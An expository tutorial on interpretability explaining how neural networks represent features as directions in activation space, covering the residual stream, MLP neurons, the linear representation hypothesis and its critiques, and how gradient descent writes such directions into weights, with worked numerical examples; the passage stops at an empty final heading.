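# Features as directions in activation space: how training produces them and how they are found

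## Neurons, layers, activation vectors and training

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These lists carry information about the input, such as that the photograph shows a dog or that the text is in French. A property like this is a *feature* of the network if the network represents it and can use it. Features form during training, an automatic process that adjusts the network until its outputs are good. Because nobody programs them in, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, have to search for them.

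Many of these researchers think that a feature is usually a *direction*, a fixed pattern across many of a layer's numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names a 1986 discussion by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues as one forerunner of this idea. Hinton and colleagues discussed how a concept can spread over several units of a network. Defining a direction precisely takes a little geometry.

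### A layer's output as a vector

A layer with three units produces three numbers for each input, such as 2, 1 and 2. These numbers form the layer's *activation vector* for that input, $a = (2, 1, 2)$, which can be drawn as a point in three-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The layer's *activation space* is the space of all the vectors it could produce. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so we can't picture their activation spaces, but the arithmetic is the same. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token.

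The *dot product* of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. With $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$,

$$a \cdot d = 2(0.6) + 1(0.8) + 2(0) = 2.0.$$

A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, which gives 3 for $a$ and 1 for $d$. A vector of length 1 is a *unit vector*, and a direction is a unit vector in activation space.

The *projection* of $a$ onto a direction is their dot product, here 2.0. A perpendicular from the tip of $a$ to the line through $d$ meets the line 2.0 units along. The projection measures how much of a direction a vector contains, so if $d$ were the direction for "this text is French", 2.0 would be the amount of French in this activation vector. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product divided by both lengths, so $2.0 / (3 \times 1) \approx 0.67$. It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they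 are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways. Doubling $a$ to $(4, 2, 4)$ doubles the projection to 4.0 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.67, because cosine similarity measures only how well the two vectors line up.

In three dimensions, two random vectors can easily have a cosine of 0.67. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of 0, so even a value of 0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

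### The residual stream and the MLP neuron

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of them that most interpretability researchers now use. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's *embedding*. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

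Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An *attention* layer moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. An *MLP* layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. If $h$ is the residual stream at some depth, one attention layer and one MLP layer update it like this:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer. The plus signs are the important part, because they mean that each layer adds to the stream and never replaces it. A layer takes dot products with the stream to get its input ("reading", in the field's jargon) and adds a vector to the stream as its output ("writing"). That vector stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

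An MLP layer consists of many *neurons*, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has one vector $k$ along which it reads and another, $v$, along which it writes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the layer's output, leaving out constant terms, as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a *nonlinearity*, a simple function that the layer applies to each neuron's number separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The result, $\sigma(x \cdot k_i)$, is the neuron's activation. The activations of all the neurons form the MLP layer's activation vector, which is distinct from the residual stream.

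Suppose the stream is $(2, 1, 2)$ again and a neuron has $k = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $v = (0, 0, -1)$. The dot product is 2.0, ReLU leaves it at 2.0, and the neuron adds $2.0 \times (0, 0, -1)$ to the stream, which becomes $(2, 1, 0)$. The neuron has detected the stream's component along $k$ and removed its component along the third axis. If the dot product had been negative, the neuron would have added nothing.

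Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use *gated* neurons, which have two reading vectors. A gated neuron takes the dot product of the stream with each reading vector, passes one of the two results through a nonlinearity, and multiplies it by the other (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add its writing vector to the stream or subtract it.

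Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Those neurons can affect the layers above only through the stream.

### Next-token prediction, loss and gradient descent

The numbers that make up every vector $k$ and $v$, every embedding and the attention layers are called *weights*. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

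A language model's main training task is *next-token prediction*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. At the top of the network, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it.

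The *loss* is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. In next-token prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. In basic training, the model is trained only to lower the average loss over a large amount of text, and the loss has no term for French, grammar or truth.

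*Gradient descent* is the method for lowering it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review *Deep Learning*, compare the weights to knobs. For each knob the training program computes how much the loss would rise if the knob went up by a tiny amount. The list of all these rates is the *gradient*, and the program moves every weight a small step against it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

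where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the rate is 2, and with a step size of 0.01 the weight goes down by 0.02. *Backpropagation*, which is the chain rule of calculus applied from the last layer back to the first, yields the rates for all the weights in one pass. In practice the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats this with fresh batches until the loss stops falling.

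### What "not designed" means

Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers, how wide, which nonlinearity), the data, the loss, and details such as the step size. Training then sets the weights, which determine the features. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. If distinguishing passages about that bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge makes the next token easier to predict, then doing so lowers the loss, and gradient descent pushes the weights towards making the distinction, even if no programmer thought of either bridge.

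Training also shapes how the vector a neuron reads relates to the vector it writes. The formula for an MLP neuron doesn't tie the two together, and in a network with random weights they are as likely to point in broadly similar directions as in broadly opposite ones. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared the two vectors in language models they trained, with up to 405 million weights. In the largest model, 83% of neurons ended up writing against the direction they respond to. The pattern appeared within the first few percent of training. It formed on ordinary text but not on the same tokens in scrambled order, so it depends on the data as well as the architecture. When Oh and colleagues stopped training partway, shuffled the writing vectors among the neurons and resumed, the writing vectors changed to fit the reading vectors they were now paired with.

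Gerstner and Schütze found a different pattern in 12 released models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tend to write along a direction they read, while neurons in the late layers tend to write against it. No one trained either set of models to produce the pattern it shows. The two results need not conflict, because these 12 models all have gated neurons and the models described above do not.

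The architecture can also rule some features in or out. In a *convolutional network*, the standard design for images in the 2010s, engineers force units at different positions in the image to share the same weights. LeCun and colleagues justify this by noting that a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere. Shared weights guarantee that the network detects the same patterns in the top left corner as in the bottom right, but training still determines what those patterns are.

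### Computer vision before 2012

For a couple of decades, people wrote the features themselves. The best-known example is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which describes a small patch of an image with 128 numbers. It measures how steeply and at what angle the brightness changes at each sample point, then divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid. In each square, it sorts the changes by angle into eight bins and adds up their steepness, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It then rescales the vector to length 1, caps every entry at 0.2 so that a few strong edges cannot dominate, and rescales again. A person settled each of these choices by experiment, stopping at a 4 × 4 grid and eight angles because more of either could make matching worse.

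HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) works similarly. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Dalal and Triggs examined each stage of the pipeline and found that detecting people needed fine bins for angle, fairly coarse bins for position, and careful normalisation of local contrast.

*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes how features like these were usually fed into a simple classifier, with training using the loss to adjust the classifier but not the features. Progress therefore depended on people inventing better features. In 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional network with every layer trained from raw pixels, was entered in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Systems were scored on how often the right category was missing from their top five guesses.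 The best hand-engineered system missed it 26.2% of the time, and AlexNet's entry, which combined seven networks, missed it 15.3% of the time. By 2014, all the top contestants relied heavily on convolutional networks, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

After training, many of the 96 small filters in AlexNet's first layer detected edges at various angles, and others responded to contrasts of colour. Gradient descent had thus produced some of the same features that the designers of SIFT and HOG had already thought of. Each of SIFT's 128 numbers measures, by design, the amount of edge at one of eight angles in one of sixteen squares. By contrast, the numbers in a learned activation vector have no meanings assigned in advance. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) noted that SIFT and HOG could be understood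 intuitively, while researchers had little idea what the layers of the new networks encoded.

### One neuron, or a direction across many

If a layer has just two gated neurons, A and B, whose values can be negative, every activation vector is a point on a plane, with A's value along one axis and B's along the other.

Suppose first that French text raises A and nothing else affects it. The feature "this text is French" then lies along the A axis, in the direction $(1, 0)$, and reading A is enough to find it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats an interpretable neuron like this as the special case in which a feature's direction runs along an axis.

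Suppose instead that French text moves the activation vector along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and legal text along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. If each feature contributes five units whenever it is present, the numbers are as follows.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Projection onto "French" | Projection onto "legal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French recipe | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
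| English contract | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| French contract | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The two projections recover both features exactly, but neither neuron is easy to interpret alone. Neuron A responds to both French recipes and English contracts, so someone who studied only that neuron might conclude that it represented nothing in particular. Neuron B's value drops from 4 to 1 when a French text is a contract.

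The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space, covers both arrangements. The second also lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions if the features can overlap somewhat, which is the idea behind superposition. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a third feature can be added at an angle to the other two.

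## What it means for a feature to be a direction

Suppose a layer has features with directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, and that on an input $x$ they are present with strengths $s_1(x), s_2(x), \dots$. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the layer's activation vector is approximately

$$h(x) \approx s_1(x)\, d_1 + s_2(x)\, d_2 + s_3(x)\, d_3 + \dots$$

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a model's activation vector as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Each feature's direction stays the same for every input, and only its weight changes.

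"Linear" describes only the step from the feature strengths to the activation vector. Elhage and colleagues note that the strengths themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A network may need many layers to compute that a passage is a contract, but it then represents the result by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. Their coauthor Chris Olah later reduced linearity to two properties in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024): features that occur together contribute the sum of what each would contribute alone, and a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction.

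The meaning of a feature's strength depends on the feature. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that for a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, the strength tends to follow the degree. For an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the strength is closer to how relevant the input makes the bridge to predicting the next token.

### Two features in three dimensions

Take a residual stream with three dimensions, in which "this text is French" has the direction $d_F = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and "this text is legal" has $d_L = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.36, so they are about 69° apart. A French contract with strength 5 for French and 10 for legal gives

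$$h = 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10\,(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (9, 4, 8).$$

The projection of $h$ onto $d_F$ is $9(0.6) + 4(0.8) = 8.6$, although the true strength is 5. The extra 3.6 is the legal feature's strength times the cosine, $10 \times 0.36$. An English contract, $(6, 0, 8)$, also projects 3.6 units onto the French direction, with no French in it at all. In general,

$$h \cdot d_i = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\, (d_j \cdot d_i),$$

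and the sum on the right is the *interference*. It vanishes if the directions are perpendicular.

In this small example, a better reading vector removes it. The vector $r = (0, 1.25, 0)$ has a dot product of 1 with $d_F$ and 0 with $d_L$, so $r \cdot h = 5$ exactly, and the dot product for the English contract is 0. But $r$ is not the French direction (their cosine similarity is 0.8). The best vector for reading a feature can therefore differ from the vector the network uses to write it.

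When there are more features than dimensions, no set of reading vectors can cancel all the interference, but a nonlinearity can filter out some of it. A neuron that reads along $d_F$, subtracts 4 and applies ReLU outputs 0 for the English contract, 4.6 for the French contract and 1 for a French recipe of strength 5. The output correctly indicates whether French is present in all three cases, but distorts its strength.

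### Why a direction is cheap to use

Because layers read by taking dot products, a neuron in the next layer needs only one reading vector, such as $r$, to respond to French. A neuron can also respond to the sum or difference of two features if its reading vector is the sum or difference of theirs. For example, the vector $(0, 0, 1.25)$ reads the legal feature without interference, and adding it to $r$ gives $(0, 1.25, 1.25)$, which reads $5 + 10 = 15$ on the French contract.

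A network could instead store whether a text is French without using a single direction. Suppose French texts land on $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ in some plane, and all other texts land on $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. No dot product separates the two groups, even with a constant $b$ added to give each point's score. For any weights, the scores of the two French points add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the other two, so the French scores cannot both be positive while the others are both negative. Two ReLU neurons can separate the groups. If one reads along $(1, 1)$ and the other along $(-1, -1)$, their outputs add up to 2 for French texts and 0 for all others. But this takes an extra layer before any other neuron can use the feature with a single dot product.

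Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can build nonlinear codes like this one and decode them over several layers. They think such codes are generally inefficient, but they call this an intuition. The arithmetic above shows that directions take little computation to use, but it doesn't show that training favours them for that reason.

### Rotating the residual stream

Nothing in the architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning. To see why, apply one rotation $R$ to everything that touches the stream: the embeddings, the vectors along which every layer reads and writes, and the token vectors at the top. Rotations preserve dot products, so for every reading vector $k$,

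$$(Rk) \cdot (Rh) = k \cdot h.$$

After the rotation, every neuron has the same activation, every attention layer moves the same information, and every token gets the same score. Barez and colleagues note that most of layer normalisation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. The rest rescales the activation vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change.

A rotation in the plane of the first two axes takes $d_F$ to $(1, 0, 0)$, $d_L$ to $(0.36, -0.48, 0.8)$, and the French contract from $(9, 4, 8)$ to $(8.6, -4.8, 8)$. French lies along the first axis in the rotated network and across two axes in the original, but the two networks give identical outputs on every text. The choice of axes therefore determines which coordinates of the stream hold French, but it doesn't affect what the network computes.

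The hidden neurons of an MLP layer are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. ReLU turns the activations $(3, -4)$ into $(3, 0)$. If we first apply the same rotation as before, the activations become $(-1.4, -4.8)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$, and no later rotation can recover the 3. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*. It makes sense to ask whether a feature lies along one of these axes, though it may not.

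Some parts of a transformer allow even more freedom than the residual stream. In an attention layer, each unit (a *head*) computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector for every token, and uses the dot product of one token's query with another's key to decide how much information to move. Doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving the first coordinate of every query leaves these dot products unchanged but changes the angles between keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a practical example in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity to other keys, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute exactly the same function. They don't dispute that the method works, but they argue that such an angle is a fact about one set of weights, and that researchers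 should show it is stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions from it.

### The weak and strong versions

The hypothesis as stated so far doesn't specify how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a *strong* version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a *weak* version, in which they represent some of them that way.

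A single well-established exception refutes the strong version, and researchers have reported several, such as days of the week that lie around a circle. Barez and colleagues take the evidence to support the weak version and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Olah would add that such an exception may undermine less of the hypothesis than it seems to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave a definition that treated two ideas as one, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features add and scale. A circular feature contradicts the first idea, but the vector for "Tuesday" can still add to the vectors of other features and grow with its strength. Olah considers the second idea more important because most methods in the field would need little change if the first were dropped.

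### Three meanings of "represented as a direction"

Researchers have used the phrase "a feature is a direction" in different senses, even for a single concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses.

- **Subspace.** Pairs of words that differ only in the concept differ by vectors that point the same way. The step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
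- **Measurement.** A linear probe, which is a simple classifier working on activation vectors, can read the concept.
- **Intervention.** Adding a certain vector to the activation vector (*steering*) changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues prove how the three relate at the very top of a language model. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final residual stream on text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for the vector of token $y$, so that the token's score is $\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)$. When one divides the probabilities of two tokens, the common factor in the softmax cancels, which leaves

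$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If the word differences for male and female all point along one direction $\bar\gamma$, then $\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$ predicts the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. So the subspace sense leads to the measurement sense. This direction can also be less mixed with correlated concepts than the one a trained probe finds. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a gender probe could partly detect French, while the direction from word differences would not.

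In the intervention sense, adding a multiple of a vector $\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda(x)$ shifts the log-odds above by that multiple of $\bar\lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$. A good steering vector for gender must therefore have a positive dot product with the gender direction among the word vectors, and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Language is one such concept, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language. Park and colleagues call concepts like these *causally separable*. Likewise, in the French contract example, adding $d_L$ does not change the reading of French along $r$. The vector for reading a concept need not be the same as the vector for changing it.

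### The causal inner product

Comparing directions requires a way to measure angles, and training doesn't determine one. The loss depends on $\lambda(x)$ and $\gamma(y)$ only through their dot products. If we double the first coordinate of every token vector $\gamma(y)$ and halve the first coordinate of every $\lambda(x)$, the predictions don't change, but the angles can. For example, if two concepts have the directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ among the token vectors, their cosine similarity rises from 0.36 to 0.69.

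Park and colleagues therefore look for an *inner product*, a generalised dot product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it a *causal inner product*. To find one they assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning its value for one concept tells you nothing about its value for a causally separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The formula they arrive at is

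$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v,$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. Using its inverse amounts to *whitening* the space, that is, rescaling it until the token vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

This does solve the problem of the doubled coordinate. If a matrix $A$ transforms all the token vectors, the covariance becomes $A\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and

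$$(Au)^\top \big(A\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\big)^{-1} (Av) = u^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v.$$

The formula also converts a reading direction into a steering vector, $\bar\lambda = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, and this conversion connects the three senses. Other formulas are possible because the theory leaves one number free for each dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for picking a unique choice.

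They tested the theory on LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights, using 27 concepts that ranged from verb endings to translation between languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the vectors of paired words, leaving out one pair, and checked whether the difference for that pair pointed in the same direction as the average. For 26 of the concepts, it matched the average much more closely than the differences between random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish, computed from single words, also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. When they added the steering vector for female to the model's final vector on "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

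### The objection from high dimensions

Park and colleagues also reported that most of their concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product respects meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that nearly all vectors in such a space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of random vectors in $d$ dimensions is close to 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ (about 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions). Whitening pushes the token vectors even closer to perpendicular, whatever the tokens mean. If there were at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make the vectors exactly perpendicular, and then any categories, including invented ones, would satisfy the theorems.

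In a follow-up study, Park and colleagues extended the method to hierarchies, such as mammals within animals, in the model Gemma-2B. Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on categories they had filled with unrelated words (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus") and found the same right angles. They also found them using random token vectors that came from no trained model. The direction for joy words was perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

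This means near-perpendicularity doesn't count as evidence, at least until someone measures cosines clearly smaller than chance would give. The other results on LLaMA-2 are much less affected, because the test with left-out word pairs used random pairs as its baseline, and random directions would not turn "king" into "queen".

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) later tested whether the causal inner product helps with a task it was not designed for, carrying concept directions from one language to another. Using 17 models, they compared a basic method, which finds a rotation that lines up the two languages, with a version that whitens first. Whitening did better 50.3% of the time across 68 combinations of model and language pair. They then replaced the real covariance matrix with a fake one that had the same amounts of variance in random directions,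 and this did better 51.0% of the time. The particular directions in the real matrix therefore gave no measurable benefit.

They did find, without looking for it, that differences between token vectors lay mostly along directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot, while concept directions in the activations lay mostly along directions in which it varies little. The steering formula gives a reason to expect this gap, since multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks components along the high-variance directions.

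Yao and colleagues conclude from the dispute that researchers should state which inner product they use when they compare a probe's weights with a steering vector. Researchers store both as lists of the same length and often compare them by cosine similarity as if they were the same kind of object. But the two transform differently under a change of coordinates, as the halved and doubled coordinates above do. Comparing them is legitimate, but the result depends on the choice of inner product.

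### A version that could turn out false

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A large share of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify linear tools such as probes and steering.

Lee and colleagues object that most of this work relies on the weak version, which no experiment can refute. Whenever a feature turns out to be curved, a defender can answer that the claim was only about some features. Smith remarks that a defender can also save the idea by defining "feature" more vaguely. Successes do not establish a general law either, because researchers can infer little about one feature from evidence about another, and new models with new activation spaces keep replacing the ones they have studied.

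Their remedy is to make the claim about one feature at a time. One must name the model $M$, the layer $l$, the feature $f$ and the distribution of inputs $D$. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\ell_f\big(W h_l(x) + b,\; f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, $f(x)$ is the correct answer, $\ell_f$ is a measure of error and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is prepared to tolerate. If $\ell_f$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means that a linear classifier must be right at least 95% of the time on inputs from $D$.

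Whether a feature appears to be a direction can depend on the test, the definition of the feature and the layer. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?") but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Only the definition of the feature had changed. The theorems of Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. In one study of a 28-layer model, for instance, probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem, so citing the theorems to justify a probe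 at layer 15 goes beyond what anyone has proved.

The inequality covers only whether a feature is *readable*, not whether the network *uses* it. Suppose every later layer reads only along vectors perpendicular to $d_F$. A probe could still recover the French feature perfectly from the activation vector, but adding or removing $d_F$ would not change the output. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second condition for use, that editing the feature in the activation vector must change the output as a real change in the feature would. Both conditions concern one feature at a time, so a network could meet them for French while storing the day of the week on a circle.

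## How gradient descent writes directions into the weights

The weights of a trained network are their random starting values plus all the small updates made by gradient descent. The simple form of each update explains much of why features end up as directions.

### Error times input

Take a linear layer that computes $h = Wx$ from an input vector $x$. Row $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the reading vector of neuron $i$. Raising the single weight $W_{ij}$ by a tiny amount raises $h_i$ by $x_j$ times that amount and leaves the other neurons alone, so by the chain rule

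$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\, x_j.$$

Backpropagation supplies the first factor. With its sign flipped it is the neuron's *error signal*, $\delta_i = -\partial L/\partial h_i$, which is positive if a higher activation would lower the loss. The gradient descent update for a batch of examples is then

$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_n \delta^{(n)}\, x^{(n)\top}.$$

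Each term in the sum is an *outer product*, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i x_j$.

Now give the updated layer a new input $z$. Its activation vector changes by

$$\Delta W\, z = \eta \sum_n \big(x^{(n)} \cdot z\big)\, \delta^{(n)}.$$

For a new input, each training example adds its error signal to the layer's output, multiplied by the dot product of the new input and the training input. The direction in activation space therefore comes from the error signals, and the training inputs determine which new inputs produce activity along it.

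Most of what is in the inputs mostly cancels out in the sum. If a property of the input tends to be positive when the error signal has one sign and negative when it has the other, its products with the error mostly have the same sign and add up. If a property is unrelated to the error, its products are positive about as often as negative. Over 10,000 examples with products of $\pm 1$, the first kind of property can contribute as much as 10,000, while the second typically contributes about 100, the square root of the number of examples.

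### One step by hand

Let the input be $x = (s, c)$, where $s$ is 1 for a French text and −1 for any other, and $c$ is 1 or −1 depending on something irrelevant, such as whether the number of words is even. The target is $s$. The hidden layer has two neurons, A and B, with no nonlinearity, and the output is $\hat y = a \cdot h$ with a fixed readout vector $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The loss on each input is $\tfrac12 (s - \hat y)^2$, which makes the error signal $\delta = (s - \hat y)\,a$. All the weights in $W$ start at zero, so the output is initially 0 on every input and the error $s - \hat y$ is $s$.

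| $s$ | $c$ | Error $s - \hat y$ | Error × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | (1, 1) |
| | | Sum | (4, 0) |

The column for $s$ has added up and the column for $c$ has cancelled. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

$$\Delta W = 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = 0.4 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0 \\ 0.32 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

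French texts now have the activation vector $(0.24, 0.32)$ and all other texts have $(-0.24, -0.32)$. The feature $s$ lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is not aligned with either neuron's axis, and $c$ has no effect on the activations. The output is $0.4s$, so each error has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, and the total loss over the four inputs has fallen from 2 to 0.72. The second step adds 0.6 times as much as the first, in the same direction. Over successive steps, the feature's strength grows from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.784 and approaches 1.

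A person chose the target and the loss function in this example, but the direction came from the starting weights of the readout vector, which are random in a real network. With a readout of $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the feature would have formed along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and with $(1, 0)$ it would have formed on neuron A alone. Both networks would give the same outputs and reach the same loss as the original.

Irrelevant properties don't always cancel exactly. If $c$ agreed with $s$ on three quarters of the inputs, the average of error times input would be $(1, 0.5)$, and after one step the layer would respond to $c$ half as strongly as to $s$. In this example, more training would correct this, because the errors would then be largest on the inputs where $c$ and $s$ disagree. If training stopped early, the network's feature for French would still include some of $c$.

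### The first step in a nonlinear network

With a nonlinearity $\sigma$, the error signal of neuron $i$ gains a factor $\sigma'(w_i \cdot x)$, the slope of the nonlinearity at that neuron's current input. The slope varies between neurons and between examples, so the error signals no longer all lie along one line. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that this hardly matters at the first step. They studied a two-layer network with random starting weights and random Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons all grow in proportion. They held the readout $a$ fixed and took one gradient step on the first layer. Up to a constant that depends on the network's size, the update is close to

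$$\mu_1\, a\, \Big(\sum_n y^{(n)} x^{(n)}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $y^{(n)}$ is the target for example $n$ and $\mu_1$ is the average slope of the nonlinearity. This has the same form as the update in the worked example. The readout is on one side, and the sum of the inputs, weighted by their targets, is on the other. Only the average slope survives, because the variations around it mostly cancel.

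A matrix that is a single outer product has *rank one*. Any matrix can be written as a weighted sum of outer products of unit vectors, where the vectors on each side are perpendicular to each other. The weights are the matrix's *singular values*. The singular values of random starting weights cluster in a band called the *bulk*. The first update can push one singular value above the bulk, creating an outlier called a *spike*. Ba and colleagues calculated how closely the spike's input-side vector aligns with the linear part of the target function. If the step is too small, the singular value stays inside the bulk and the alignment is zero.

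They then trained a new readout on fresh data to see how much the single step had helped. With a step size that stayed constant as the network grew, the network did better than with random weights but still could not beat the best linear predictor. With a step size that grew with the square root of the number of neurons, it could beat that predictor for some targets. One direction is enough because a strong feature pushes the neurons into the curved part of their nonlinearity, where they can fit a nonlinear function of that feature.

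Real data rarely satisfy the convenient assumption that inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) showed in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* that when inputs vary much more along one direction than along the others, the gradient is often close to a sum of two outer products. One is aligned with the inputs weighted by their errors, as before, and the other with the direction in which the data vary most. The first is weaker with ReLU than with smooth nonlinearities, and adding noise to the inputs strengthens it. The directions that form therefore depend on the shape of the data and the choice of nonlinearity, as well as on what predicts the target.

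### Learning more than one direction

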